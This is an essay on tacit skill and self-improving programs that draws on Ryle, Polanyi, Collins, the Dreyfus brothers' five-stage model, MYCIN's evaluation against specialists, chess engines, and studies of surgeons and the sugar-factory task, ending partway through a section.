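# Tacit skill and self-improvement: can a system improve competence it cannot represent explicitly?

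## What does it mean for a program to have a skill it cannot describe?

Tacit skill is competence that its possessor can show in performance but cannot fully state. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. In artificial intelligence, a program improves itself when it changes itself and then performs better. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts act from know-how that is not a set of rules. Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s nonetheless tried to match experts by writing rules, and some of them built programs that could inspect and edit their own rules. If Dreyfus was right, such a program would seemingly be able to improve only the part of its competence that somebody had written down.

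Whether that follows depends on who lacks the description (the expert, the programmer or the program) and on what counts as an improvement.

### Know-how and tacit knowledge

Philosophers separate knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that nobody can build know-how out of facts alone. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Teaching him another maxim about when to use the others does not help, because he then has to apply that one too, and so on forever.

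Ryle held that one can always in principle explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he claimed that having the explanation does not give anyone the skill.

Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, reply that know-how is knowledge of facts held in a practical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains their answer to the regress, which is that using knowledge can be more like a reflex than a deliberate act, and so needs no further maxim to guide it. A computer stops the regress in much the same way, because its hardware executes an instruction without needing another instruction on how to do so. Even a program made entirely of readable rules therefore relies on a process for executing them that the rules need not describe.

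The term "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) wrote that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong one, and still ride without trouble. Polanyi also gave the rule for balancing, though nobody learns to ride by studying it. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle: r ∝ v²/α. At twice the speed, the same tilt requires a curve with four times the radius.

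Polanyi also had laboratory evidence. Around 1950 the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when questioned. Eriksen disputed the result for some years but, according to Polanyi, later accepted it. The experimenters had a list of the shock syllables, so they could have named the ones the subjects could not.

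The claim that a skill "cannot be stated" has a weak and a strong reading, and *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide from the London School of Economics, finds both in Polanyi's work. On the weak reading, the rules of a skill can work even if the skilled person cannot specify them. On the strong reading, the rules are not the kind of thing that anyone could specify. The guide also recounts an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor: an organism can know how to do something without knowing how it is done, but there must be an answer to how it is done. Polanyi (1962) partly accepted this in *Tacit Knowing*, allowing that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that people may yet find out how cyclists balance. He added that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

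The bicycle example supports only the weak reading, since Polanyi could write down a formula for balancing on one. The weak reading is enough to raise the problem about self-improvement, because a learner who lacks a description of a skill cannot work from it, even if someone else has it.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge covers what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language or the understanding a cyclist needs to ride in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins held that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge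 "as far as we can foresee".

Collins had also argued that computers would never drive in traffic, because doing so takes social knowledge. In *The Rise of the Machine*, the philosopher Charles Lowney (2026) points out that self-driving cars now do this, though he thinks Collins still picked out an important kind of skill. Collins counts building a machine as a way of making knowledge explicit, because nobody would build one they could not use or interpret, so he could reply that engineers who build a working machine have made the skill explicit. That reply is harder to defend for neural networks, which acquire their behaviour by training. Lowney notes that programmers have no direct access to what a network's intermediate parts are doing. Getting a machine to perform a skill is probably a separate achievement from stating the skill.

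### Symbolic programs and where their rules came from

A symbolic program holds its knowledge as rules, facts or procedures written in symbols that people can read. MYCIN, a standard example from the 1970s, advised physicians on infectious diseases. Much of its knowledge took the form of if-then rules: if the laboratory reports certain features, then suspect a certain organism, with a certain degree of confidence. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes three programs that shared one store of knowledge. One ran the consultation, another explained and justified the advice, and the third let experts update the store. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter on the same project, keeping medical knowledge separate from the code that used it gave engineers considerable flexibility. They could correct a rule about bacteria without changing that code. A neural network's competence,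 by contrast, lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can go through them and find the rule about bacteria.

The object level of a program is the part that does the task, and the metalevel is the part that inspects, controls or edits the object level. MYCIN's rules about disease belong to its object level. When a clinician thought MYCIN had gone wrong, the faulty rule was hard to trace, so researchers added a second program, TEIRESIAS, whose rules were about the forms of MYCIN's rules. *Advanced Information Systems*, an overview of the field, reports that TEIRESIAS could explain MYCIN's decisions and help the clinician amend the rules behind a wrong conclusion. TEIRESIAS worked at the metalevel, although the medical correction still came from a person. The metalevel works with a description of the object level, called the program's self-model. In a reflective program,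 the self-model is linked to the running program, so editing the model changes what the program does.

Engineers first had to get the rules out of experts, which proved difficult. *Knowledge Engineering* defines this job, knowledge acquisition, as the "transfer and transformation" of expertise from a source to a program, and the transformation matters as much as the transfer. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) gave the example of PUFF, a program that interpreted lung function tests and whose knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules. No textbook contained these rules; engineers extracted and refined them while working with a single expert.

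Part of the difficulty was relational. Experts leave out what seems too obvious to say. A patient interviewer can correct that, but other obstacles are harder to remove. Polanyi observed that medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside. An expert who gives an engineer good rules may therefore not be passing on the perceptual skill needed to apply them. A physician can presumably also be wrong about how she diagnoses, just as a cyclist can be sincerely wrong about how he balances. The rules she gives the program may be good, and may even outperform her, without describing what she does.

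### Two gaps

All this concerns the expert gap, which Dreyfus wrote about: the distance between a human expert's skill and the rules written into a program. A program that tries to improve itself faces a different gap, the self-model gap, between what it does and what its self-model describes it as doing. The two are easy to confuse because "the program cannot represent the skill" can mean either.

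Suppose a bakery program uses three rules to decide when dough is ready, based on time, temperature and height. Its self-model lists all three rules exactly, along with the order in which the program applies them, so there is no self-model gap. The expert gap is still wide, because the baker judges better than the program by pressing the dough with a finger, in a way that she cannot explain and that no rule captures. The program could not find what it lacks by studying its self-model, because the baker's skill was never in the program.

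A program can play noughts and crosses without ever losing by following a short ranked list of rules. An expert has nothing to add about sound play, so there is no expert gap. But suppose the program's self-model lists the rules without their ranking. When the program could either complete its own line or block its opponent's, it always completes its own and wins. The self-model contains both rules but no reason to prefer one, so a metalevel working from it could not predict the move or work out where in the ranking to add a new rule. The program therefore cannot describe its own skill, even though the skill is simple enough for a child to describe.

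A symbolic program can always read its own code, including the ranking, so in noughts and crosses a self-model gap can fairly be called an oversight. But in larger programs, having every line of code is not the same as having a representation of what the lines achieve together. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* criticised MYCIN on these grounds, even though people could read its rules. The rules linked findings to diagnoses but did not state how they fitted together, what strategy they served, or what understanding of disease justified them. The paper argued that making this knowledge explicit would make the system easier to understand and modify.

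MYCIN shows both gaps. The physicians knew the medical reasons behind a rule, but the program did not contain them, so their absence belongs to the expert gap. The strategy shaped MYCIN's behavior, but no rule stated it, so a metalevel that read only the rules would have missed it.

The two gaps also have different remedies. A program can narrow its self-model gap by examining itself more closely, since everything it needs is already inside it. To close an expert gap, it needs information from outside, either from the expert or from trying things and seeing what works. If Dreyfus was entirely right about experts, then rule-based programs lack much of what experts have. To conclude that such a program cannot improve, we need two further premises. The first is that a program can improve only what it explicitly represents, meaning what it can read, reason about and edit. The second is that it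 cannot come to represent the rest. Neither premise is about human expertise, so each needs its own evidence.

### Three senses of "improve"

The most modest way for a program to improve is to do the same things faster. If MYCIN stored the result of a long chain of rules and reused it for the next similar patient, it would give the same advice sooner. This kind of change is comparatively easy to check by running both versions, because the new one should give the same answers as the old one.

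Doing new things is harder. It includes getting right what the program used to get wrong, such as recognising a disease it had always missed. The old version can't serve as a guide because it was mistaken, so the program needs another standard of success. Speed and novelty can overlap. A chess program that examines positions twice as fast can look further ahead in the time allowed and find moves it would never have found before. But this gain comes from doing more of what the program already did, and the program won't learn anything it had no means of working out just by running faster.

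A program can also get better at improving itself. This changes the metalevel, the processes that find, test or select changes to the object level. The evidence has to come from later rounds, in which the program should find improvements sooner, or find better ones, than it would have with the old method. A single good improvement is not evidence of this, nor is a long series in which each improvement takes as much effort as the last. If the program works from a self-model, that model must cover the improving machinery as well as the task. A perfect description of how it plays chess, for example, would leave out how it changes its play.

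The differences between these senses matter because a limit on one does not necessarily limit the others. For example, a program might store results to speed up a skill it cannot describe, but still be unable to extend that skill.

The question concerns a program with an object level, which performs a task, and a metalevel, which changes the object level. The metalevel explicitly represents only part of the object level's competence, the articulated part. Can its changes improve the rest, and in which of the three senses? If they can, must the metalevel first add the skill to its self-model, or is it enough to make changes and keep those that raise a performance measure, a score that shows how well the program did but not why?

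## What did Dreyfus claim about expertise and how experts improve?

Hubert Dreyfus developed his account of expertise with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley. They thought that people begin a skill by following rules and stop relying on them as they improve. They set this out in a 1980 report funded by the US Air Force, and reached a wider public with *Mind over Machine* (1986). That book discussed expert systems, programs like MYCIN that give specialist advice using rules from human experts.

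### From rules to cases

*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) called the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. In later work, the brothers called them novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The 1980 competence stage is roughly the later advanced beginner stage.

In a later essay, *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus follow a driver and a chess player through the later set of stages. The novice driver learns to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. He can apply this rule on his first day because he needs no driving experience to read a dial. The novice chess player learns a value for each piece and a rule to exchange pieces whenever he captures more value than he loses. Such rules work badly on their own. In *The Five-Stage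 Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) pointed out that a car stalls if the driver changes up too soon on a hill, and that an opponent can easily trap the chess player by sacrificing a valuable piece.

The advanced beginner also listens to the engine, shifting up when it seems to race and down when it seems to strain. No list of features captures these sounds, so he has to learn them from examples. A chess player at this stage learns to recognise a weakened king's side in the same way.

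Soon the learner notices more than he can handle. He becomes competent by choosing a plan, which lets him ignore whatever does not bear on it. A competent driver leaving a motorway considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in. He decides he is going too fast, then chooses whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. A competent chess player may decide to attack the king and accept losses elsewhere on the board. Both feel responsible for the result because they chose the plan.

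The proficient driver feels that he is going too fast but must still decide what to do about it, whereas an expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator. Likewise, a chess master sees at once that she should attack and then calculates how, while a grandmaster usually sees the move at once too and can play well at five to ten seconds a move. The brothers attributed this expert ability to an enormous stock of familiar situations, each linked to a response. In the essay, they cited an estimate of 50,000 types of chess position, and Stuart Dreyfus gave 100,000 in 2004.

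The evidence for the stages came mainly from people's descriptions of their own learning. For the 1980 report, the brothers drew on an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, a psychologist's work on how chess players see the board, interviews with pilots, and flight manuals. They distrusted laboratory experiments, which they thought removed the familiar surroundings that skilled people rely on. But self-description is risky evidence for a theory in which experts cannot say how they do what they do. We can learn from it what expertise feels like, but experts may follow rules without being aware of it.

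### Learning without theory

For self-improvement, the most important step is the one from competent to proficient. The brothers held that a learner becomes proficient if, and only if, he absorbs experience without theorising about it. Good results strengthen the responses that led to them, and bad results inhibit the responses that caused them. The learner gradually stops relying on rules and becomes able to tell situations apart and respond to each.

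The Dreyfus brothers give the example of a driver in a hurry who overtakes dangerously and avoids an accident only because the other driver reacts quickly. He might respond by revising a rule, deciding never to rush or to overtake only when it is exceedingly safe. The brothers thought this would leave him timid and merely competent. If he instead felt the full force of what happened, without asking what went wrong or why, they thought he would also be less likely to overtake in similar situations, but would have a much better chance of eventually becoming a relaxed and expert driver.

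The online essay prints this example in square brackets, as it does other rough passages and notes about material to insert. Stuart Dreyfus left the example out of his 2004 article, an earlier version of which was the first chapter of *Mind over Machine*. But he made the same general claim in the article, that a learner who seeks "the safety of rules" will not get beyond competence. He even recommended brooding over mistakes and replaying them move by move, as long as the aim is to let them sink in rather than to analyse them.

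Part of the claim is true by definition. If a competent driver is one who drives by rules, then a driver who responds to every mishap with a new rule will stay at that level. The further claim that he will drive worse than someone who absorbs the experience is worth testing. Stuart Dreyfus cited Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which trainees who did not stay emotionally involved stopped developing and eventually burned out. Benner relied on interviews and observation, which can show that involved nurses do better but cannot easily show why. For example, talented nurses might become more involved because the work goes well for them.

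If the Dreyfus brothers were right, people constantly improve skills that they do not explicitly represent. That would contradict the premise that a system can improve only what it explicitly represents, at least as a general claim about learners. Their account casts doubt only on reaching expertise by continually revising rules. It gives no reason to think that reflective programs cannot improve in other ways.

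Stuart Dreyfus did see one obstacle for machines: they do not care how things turn out. He quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at attaining their goal but do not give a damn about winning. In his account, though, the learner's joy and remorse strengthen the choices that worked and weaken the ones that did not. A performance measure might do the same for a program without any feeling. The Dreyfus brothers changed their minds more than once about whether neural networks could learn as the brain does.

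### Why experts give beginners' rules

Feigenbaum, who described how engineers built PUFF from one expert's knowledge of lung function, thought experts struggle to state their rules because practice has made them automatic. A child tying her shoelaces has to think hard about each step. With practice her knowledge becomes "compiled", like a program translated into a form a computer can run directly, and no longer needs her attention. On this view the expert still uses the rules, and the engineer's job is to recover them.

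Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought experts had no underlying rules for engineers to recover. When an engineer asks an expert for his rules, the expert gives the ones he learnt as a student and no longer uses. A program can apply those rules faster and more accurately than any student, with far more facts in memory, but they concluded that it would be "at best competent". They compared the engineers to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro how to recognise piety and got examples instead of a rule. Feigenbaum had the same trouble with experts, who would accept a rule he suggested and then add that it isn't true once you have seen enough patients or rocks. He complained that knowledge then threatens to become "ten thousand special cases", and the brothers replied that expert knowledge is exactly that.

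Both explanations predict that experts will have trouble stating rules, so this trouble is not evidence for one over the other. PUFF is difficult for the Dreyfus brothers to explain, because no textbook contained its rules and so its expert was not merely reciting what he had learnt as a student. He may have worked them out with the engineers by looking at how he judged particular cases. The rules would then be new descriptions of his skill, which is not what Feigenbaum's explanation implies or what the Dreyfus brothers predicted.

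Special cases do not rule out a program either, since a computer can easily store 100,000 of them. The hard part is recognising which case it faces, and experts cannot explain how they do this. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded in 1980 that when people learn to recognise something like a weakened king's side in chess, the brain might store what they learn as abstract rules about simple features. They said that no argument in principle rules this out, but that there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" for it.

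So in 1980 they were predicting how the evidence would turn out. In the later essay they made a much stronger claim, that no amount of rules and facts can capture what an expert knows. Describing the expert's vast experience does not establish this, because that experience might itself be stored as rules.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and an old opponent of Dreyfus, thought it was. The psychologists Gobet and Chassy point out in *Expertise and Intuition* that the two men agreed that intuition is fast and fluid, depends on perception, and takes long practice. In Simon's theory, a chess player learns a great many patterns of pieces, each paired with a possible move. These pairs are if-then rules, though the player may never have put them into words.

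The brothers objected that a chess position contains several such patterns, which may suggest different moves, and that Simon did not explain how the player chooses between them. They believed that a player stores the position as an unanalysable whole. A program called CHUMP chose between competing moves by counting how many patterns favoured each and how often it had seen them together. It learnt the patterns and moves from masters' games, so it needed no expert to state the rules. But it played weakly because it could not look ahead, so it hardly proves that stored patterns are enough for expert play.

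### Does applying a rule take another rule?

Ryle's regress is another argument that some skills are not rules, and it does not depend on studying experts. He illustrated it with a chess player who knows every maxim but not when to use it. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus later observed that a driving instructor gives the novice no rule for working out that what a mirror shows is behind her, or for telling a truck from a motorcycle. The novice already has these everyday skills.

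The regress argument soundly shows that people must at some point respond to a situation without consulting a rule, or they could never begin to apply one. But it does not establish how much of a skill works without rules. An expert might respond directly to a few simple features and use thousands of rules for everything else. Nor does it establish that nobody can describe the direct response. An instructor could easily tell a novice that mirrors show what is behind her, and leaves it out only because everyone knows it. Rousse and Dreyfus have a better example of something hard to describe, the smell of burning olive oil, which a cook has to learn by smelling it. But the regress does not explain why smells are hard to describe.

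People did some of the work of applying MYCIN's rules. For example, purpura, purple patches caused by bleeding under the skin, is a useful sign of one type of meningitis, but a rule about purpura helps only if somebody can recognise it on a patient. A doctor did this before the information reached MYCIN. A reflective program also depends on a process that executes its rules, but the regress does not prevent the program from having an accurate description of that process, or from editing it.

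### How experts reflect on their intuitions

In *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers wrote that experts can examine their own intuitions in order to challenge and perhaps improve them. They called this deliberative rationality, as distinct from calculative rationality, the reasoning from rules and features that beginners do. An expert who deliberates asks whether she is seeing the situation in the right way, rather than trying to work out which rules she follows. One danger is tunnel vision, when an early impression affects how she interprets everything that happens next. To guard against it, she can try to see the situation differently or ask colleagues who may disagree.

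Chess players reflect in this way when they look ahead. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, quote a passage from *Mind over Machine* about a master who senses an opportunity that she cannot yet see. She works through a sequence of moves, which gives her more positions to judge by intuition.

Rousse and Dreyfus call this kind of reflection perspectival deliberation, and they suggest it saved a life in the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in 1949. A crew of firefighters was running uphill through tall grass with the fire gaining on them. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, had treated the grass as something to push through, but then realised he could burn it. He lit a fire in front of the crew and lay down in the ashes. He survived. The others did not follow him, and thirteen of them died. Rousse and Dreyfus think Dodge turned his attention to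 a detail that had seemed unimportant, and a new way of seeing the situation came to him. This is only a plausible reconstruction. They also credit his background knowledge of how fires behave, and he may have reasoned explicitly that fire cannot burn the same grass twice.

An expert can deliberate in this way without a description of her skill. She changes what she attends to or imagines a later stage of the situation, and her skill supplies a new response. Similarly, a chess program's metalevel could use a procedure it cannot explain to judge positions several moves ahead, then choose the move that leads to the best one. The program would play better even though its judgement of any single position stayed the same.

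Rousse and Dreyfus also describe a case in which an explicit rule helps an expert. A man walking through an unfamiliar park keeps nearly tripping over tree roots, so he tells himself to lift his foot higher whenever he sees one. They say this can improve his skill on those paths. It seems that the driver who resolves to overtake more cautiously could benefit in the same way. They might reply that the walker's rule is temporary, because he will stop needing it as he gets used to the park. But then revising a rule can still be a step towards expertise, and the claim that people become proficient only by learning without theory is too strong.

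### The evidence from chess

The brothers did try one experiment. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers that he heard at about one a second while he played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. According to Stuart Dreyfus, Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games. The brothers took this to show that a master can play fluently even when his analytical mind is busy with arithmetic and he has no time to plan.

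The experiment is weak evidence, because they tested only one player and reported few details. Gobet and Chassy complain that the book leaves out how far apart the two players were in strength, whether Kaplan played differently when he was not adding, and whether the setting affected his opponent. Without games in which Kaplan played at the same speed and did no sums, we cannot tell how much the sums weakened his play. He might have played considerably worse than usual and still beaten a weaker opponent.

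Larger controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues in 1995, however, found that players chose substantially worse moves when a second task interfered with the part of working memory that directs attention. These experiments used tactical positions, which require precise short-term calculation, so a defender of Dreyfus could say that Kaplan was instead playing intuitively for long-term advantage. Gobet and Chassy doubt this because nearly every game between masters has moments when tactics become crucial.

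Even if Kaplan had played exactly as well with the sums as without them, the result would not have settled what the brothers wanted to know. It would have shown that good moves do not depend on conscious analysis. But Simon's stored patterns and Feigenbaum's compiled rules are also meant to work without conscious attention, so their theories would predict the same result.

Gobet and Chassy accept that intuition matters a great deal in chess. In one study they cite, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than one in twenty. In another, results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, accounted for 81% of the variation in players' ratings at ordinary chess, at about three minutes a move, so the best players at fast chess are mostly the best at slow chess too. Other studies found that players get worse when they have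 less time to think. Both findings can be true, because everybody could play better with more time and still finish in much the same order.

They also object to the stages themselves. Someone can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another, which makes it doubtful that the person has reached a single stage. And in physics, development seems to go in the opposite direction from the one the brothers described. Experts classify problems by abstract principles, while novices go by concrete surface details.

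Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus reply that critics have attacked a caricature. *Mind over Machine* claimed that experts do not solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". In an unfamiliar situation an expert may reason like a beginner, and nobody is at the same stage in everything they do. Stuart Dreyfus had argued in 1982 that looking ahead is practical in chess because a future position is as complete and meaningful to the player as the present one, which is not true of most other skills. He added that strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, so calculation cannot be crucial.

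This reply refutes the charge that the brothers denied that experts ever think ahead. But the claim is hard to test without an independent way to tell when things are "proceeding normally". If things count as normal whenever the expert does not need to deliberate, the claim is trivial. Players in a serious chess game average about three minutes a move, so either they deliberate a good deal when things are normal or much of an ordinary game is not normal.

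The philosopher Barbara Montero challenges Dreyfus's account of intuition. In *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, Montero and Evans (2011) acknowledge that Dreyfus allowed analysis a place in chess, but they dispute his view that this analysis rests on perceptions for which the player has no reasons. They argue that even the apparently intuitive parts of chess are rational, in the sense that players can justify what they do. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2018) later argued from two small studies and players' own reports that people deliberate consciously even in games that allow each player one minute in total.

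Dreyfus could fairly answer that the reason a player gives for a move may not be how she found it, and that a conscious thought during a fast game may not have determined the move. But a player who can say why a move was good has an explicit reason to check and correct, even if she found the move by intuition. To that extent, Montero's view allows more scope than Dreyfus's for improving a skill by thinking about it.

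### Programs that matched experts

The brothers' most testable claim about programs is that a program cannot rival the experts whose rules it uses. Yu, Fagan and colleagues had already tested MYCIN against specialists in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each recommended drugs based on written summaries of the cases. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received to these recommendations.

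Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. The specialists were not told that a computer had produced some of them. They judged each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two as acceptable.

| Source of prescription | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most raters accepted it, out of 10 | Cases in which it failed to cover a treatable organism |
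|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

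MYCIN came first, with 65% against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. It beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, which could easily be luck with ten cases. The researchers' overall statistical test shows that the prescribers were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin alone, and the other four raters rejected this because they would have added a second drug. The safer conclusion is that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, which already contradicts the claim that such programs are at best competent.

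Yu and colleagues credited the result partly to MYCIN's thoroughness. A rare disease stayed in the program once somebody had entered it, and the program checked every risk factor systematically. Of the seven prescriptions that failed to cover a treatable organism, five were for a patient with tuberculous meningitis. One subtle clue in that case was that the symptoms had begun a week before admission.

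A defender of Dreyfus could reasonably object that the test suited MYCIN. Everybody worked from a written summary, so somebody else had already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. The specialists couldn't use what they might have noticed at the bedside, and MYCIN might well have done badly if it had needed to examine patients itself. But the brothers said that programs fall short of experts in every area, including narrow ones like diagnosis. To keep the claim, they would have to restrict it to tasks that include noticing the relevant features.

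MYCIN's prescriptions were as good as the specialists', even though it lacked their intuition. The gap between what physicians know and what the program's rules contained may have been as wide as Dreyfus thought, but the program made up for it by being thorough.

According to Gobet and Chassy, Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that expert chess takes intuition, and that programs relying on heuristic search could not reach that level. Such programs examine many possible sequences of moves, using rules of thumb to decide which to pursue and how good the resulting positions are. Searching made up for their lack of intuition. In 1997 one of them, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people suggested that its programmers had given it unfair help, but Gobet and Chassy found no support for this and pointed to later matches. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on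 a standard PC, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. Grandmasters commenting on the last game thought some of the program's manoeuvres were primitive until they turned out to have deep strategic value.

Expert intuition can also be poor in positions that textbooks call elementary. Playing a king and queen against a king and rook, grandmasters took on average four times as long to win as the best line of play, and in many cases would only have drawn.

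Deep Blue refutes Dreyfus's prediction about heuristic search, but it tests the claim about experts' rules less directly than MYCIN does. Its strength came largely from looking ahead, so its victory does not show that a program could play as well by following the rules a grandmaster would give an engineer. A program can therefore improve itself in other ways besides using a better description of expert intuition. A chess program, for example, can search further without a description of how Kasparov chose his moves.

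## Do people improve skills they cannot describe?

The Dreyfus brothers thought that people become experts by absorbing experience without theorising about it, but most of their evidence came from people's accounts of their own learning. Other researchers have measured what people can do separately from what they can say about it. If people get better at a task but still describe it as poorly as before, then at least one kind of learner can improve without a good description.

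### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons often teach an operation by describing it as they perform it. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons at the University of Southern California as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to a watching trainee. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as they could, and afterwards to describe the whole procedure again from memory.

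To find out what was missing, the researchers needed a list to compare with the recordings. They could not find a standard one, so they made their own using cognitive task analysis, a method of structured interviews meant to bring out the thinking behind a task. An interviewer reviewed the recordings and questioned the same three surgeons about the decisions they had made. The researchers used the answers to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions. (The printed list has 16 decisions, but parts of the paper say 14.) The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

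| Surgeon | Steps for which the surgeon said what to do | Steps for which the surgeon said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even the most thorough of the three surgeons did not explain how to do half of the steps and left out 57% of the decisions. The other two left out at least 70% of these explanations and more than 60% of the decisions.

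*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports similar results for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers again filmed and interviewed three surgeons, and interviewed three more for the full list. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the 27 actions, 73% of the five decisions and 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Other experts probably do the same. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that experts in various fields often omit critical judgements and decisions when they describe a difficult task.

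Both teams thought years of practice had made the surgeons' knowledge automatic, so the surgeons could no longer consciously access it. This resembles Feigenbaum's idea that an expert's rules become compiled. But neither study followed surgeons from their training onwards, so neither can show that the surgeons could once state what they now leave out.

The surgeons may still have been able to describe what they omitted. The lists contained only what some surgeon had said in an interview, so they could not include a skill that no surgeon could describe. Many of the omissions are therefore relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since surgeons could state them when asked. When interviewers prompted the cricothyrotomy surgeons, the share of the list that they described rose from 44% to 66%. They may have performed the remaining third without being able to describe it, or they may have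 operated differently from the colleagues whose answers went into the list.

The lists may also miss the hardest parts of the skill. One decision in a colonoscopy is how much the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads this learns that there is a limit, but not what it feels like to reach it.

A fuller description does seem to help trainees. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (2011), Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues interviewed six surgeons about cricothyrotomy, asked each to correct the write-up, and merged the results into one list for all six to review. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two groups. The 12 who learnt from materials based on the list averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the operation on a model, while the 14 who had the usual lecture, demonstration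 and practice averaged 15.14.

However, the researchers based the scoring checklist and the teaching materials on the same interviews, which gave the first group an advantage. That group also had a different instructor, who was one of the six surgeons. The result is still some evidence that describing a skill can help people learn it, even if experts can perform it without a description.

### The sugar factory

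The surgeons were already experts, so these studies don't show anyone improving a skill they couldn't describe. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people who were still learning. In their best-known task, people ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at a target level by choosing how many workers to employ at each turn.

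*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) gives the factory's equation as Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁, where Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the workforce in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output. Workforce and output both stay between 1 and 12. On about two thirds of turns, output also shifts up or down by one at random.

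The minus sign makes the factory confusing. If it has just made 5,000 tons, hiring 800 workers raises output to 11,000 tons, but keeping the same 800 for another turn lowers it to 5,000 again. Someone who knew the equation could add the current output to the target, in thousands of tons, and halve the result to get the number of workers in hundreds. With a current output of 5,000 tons and a target of 9,000, that means hiring 700 workers, which gives 9,000 tons before the random shift.

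Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling systems like this but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction did improve their answers. People who controlled the factory well even tended to answer fewer questions correctly than people who controlled it badly. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think there were two ways of learning: an effortful one that people can report on, and a passive one that picks up which events go together.

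Eleven years later, Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, offered a possible explanation that was more ordinary. The questions asked what would happen in many different situations, such as employing 900 workers after an output of 6,000 tons. Someone who quickly gets the factory to its target and keeps it there sees few of these situations, while someone who struggles sees many. The person who struggles may therefore answer more questions correctly, even if both people learn in the same way.

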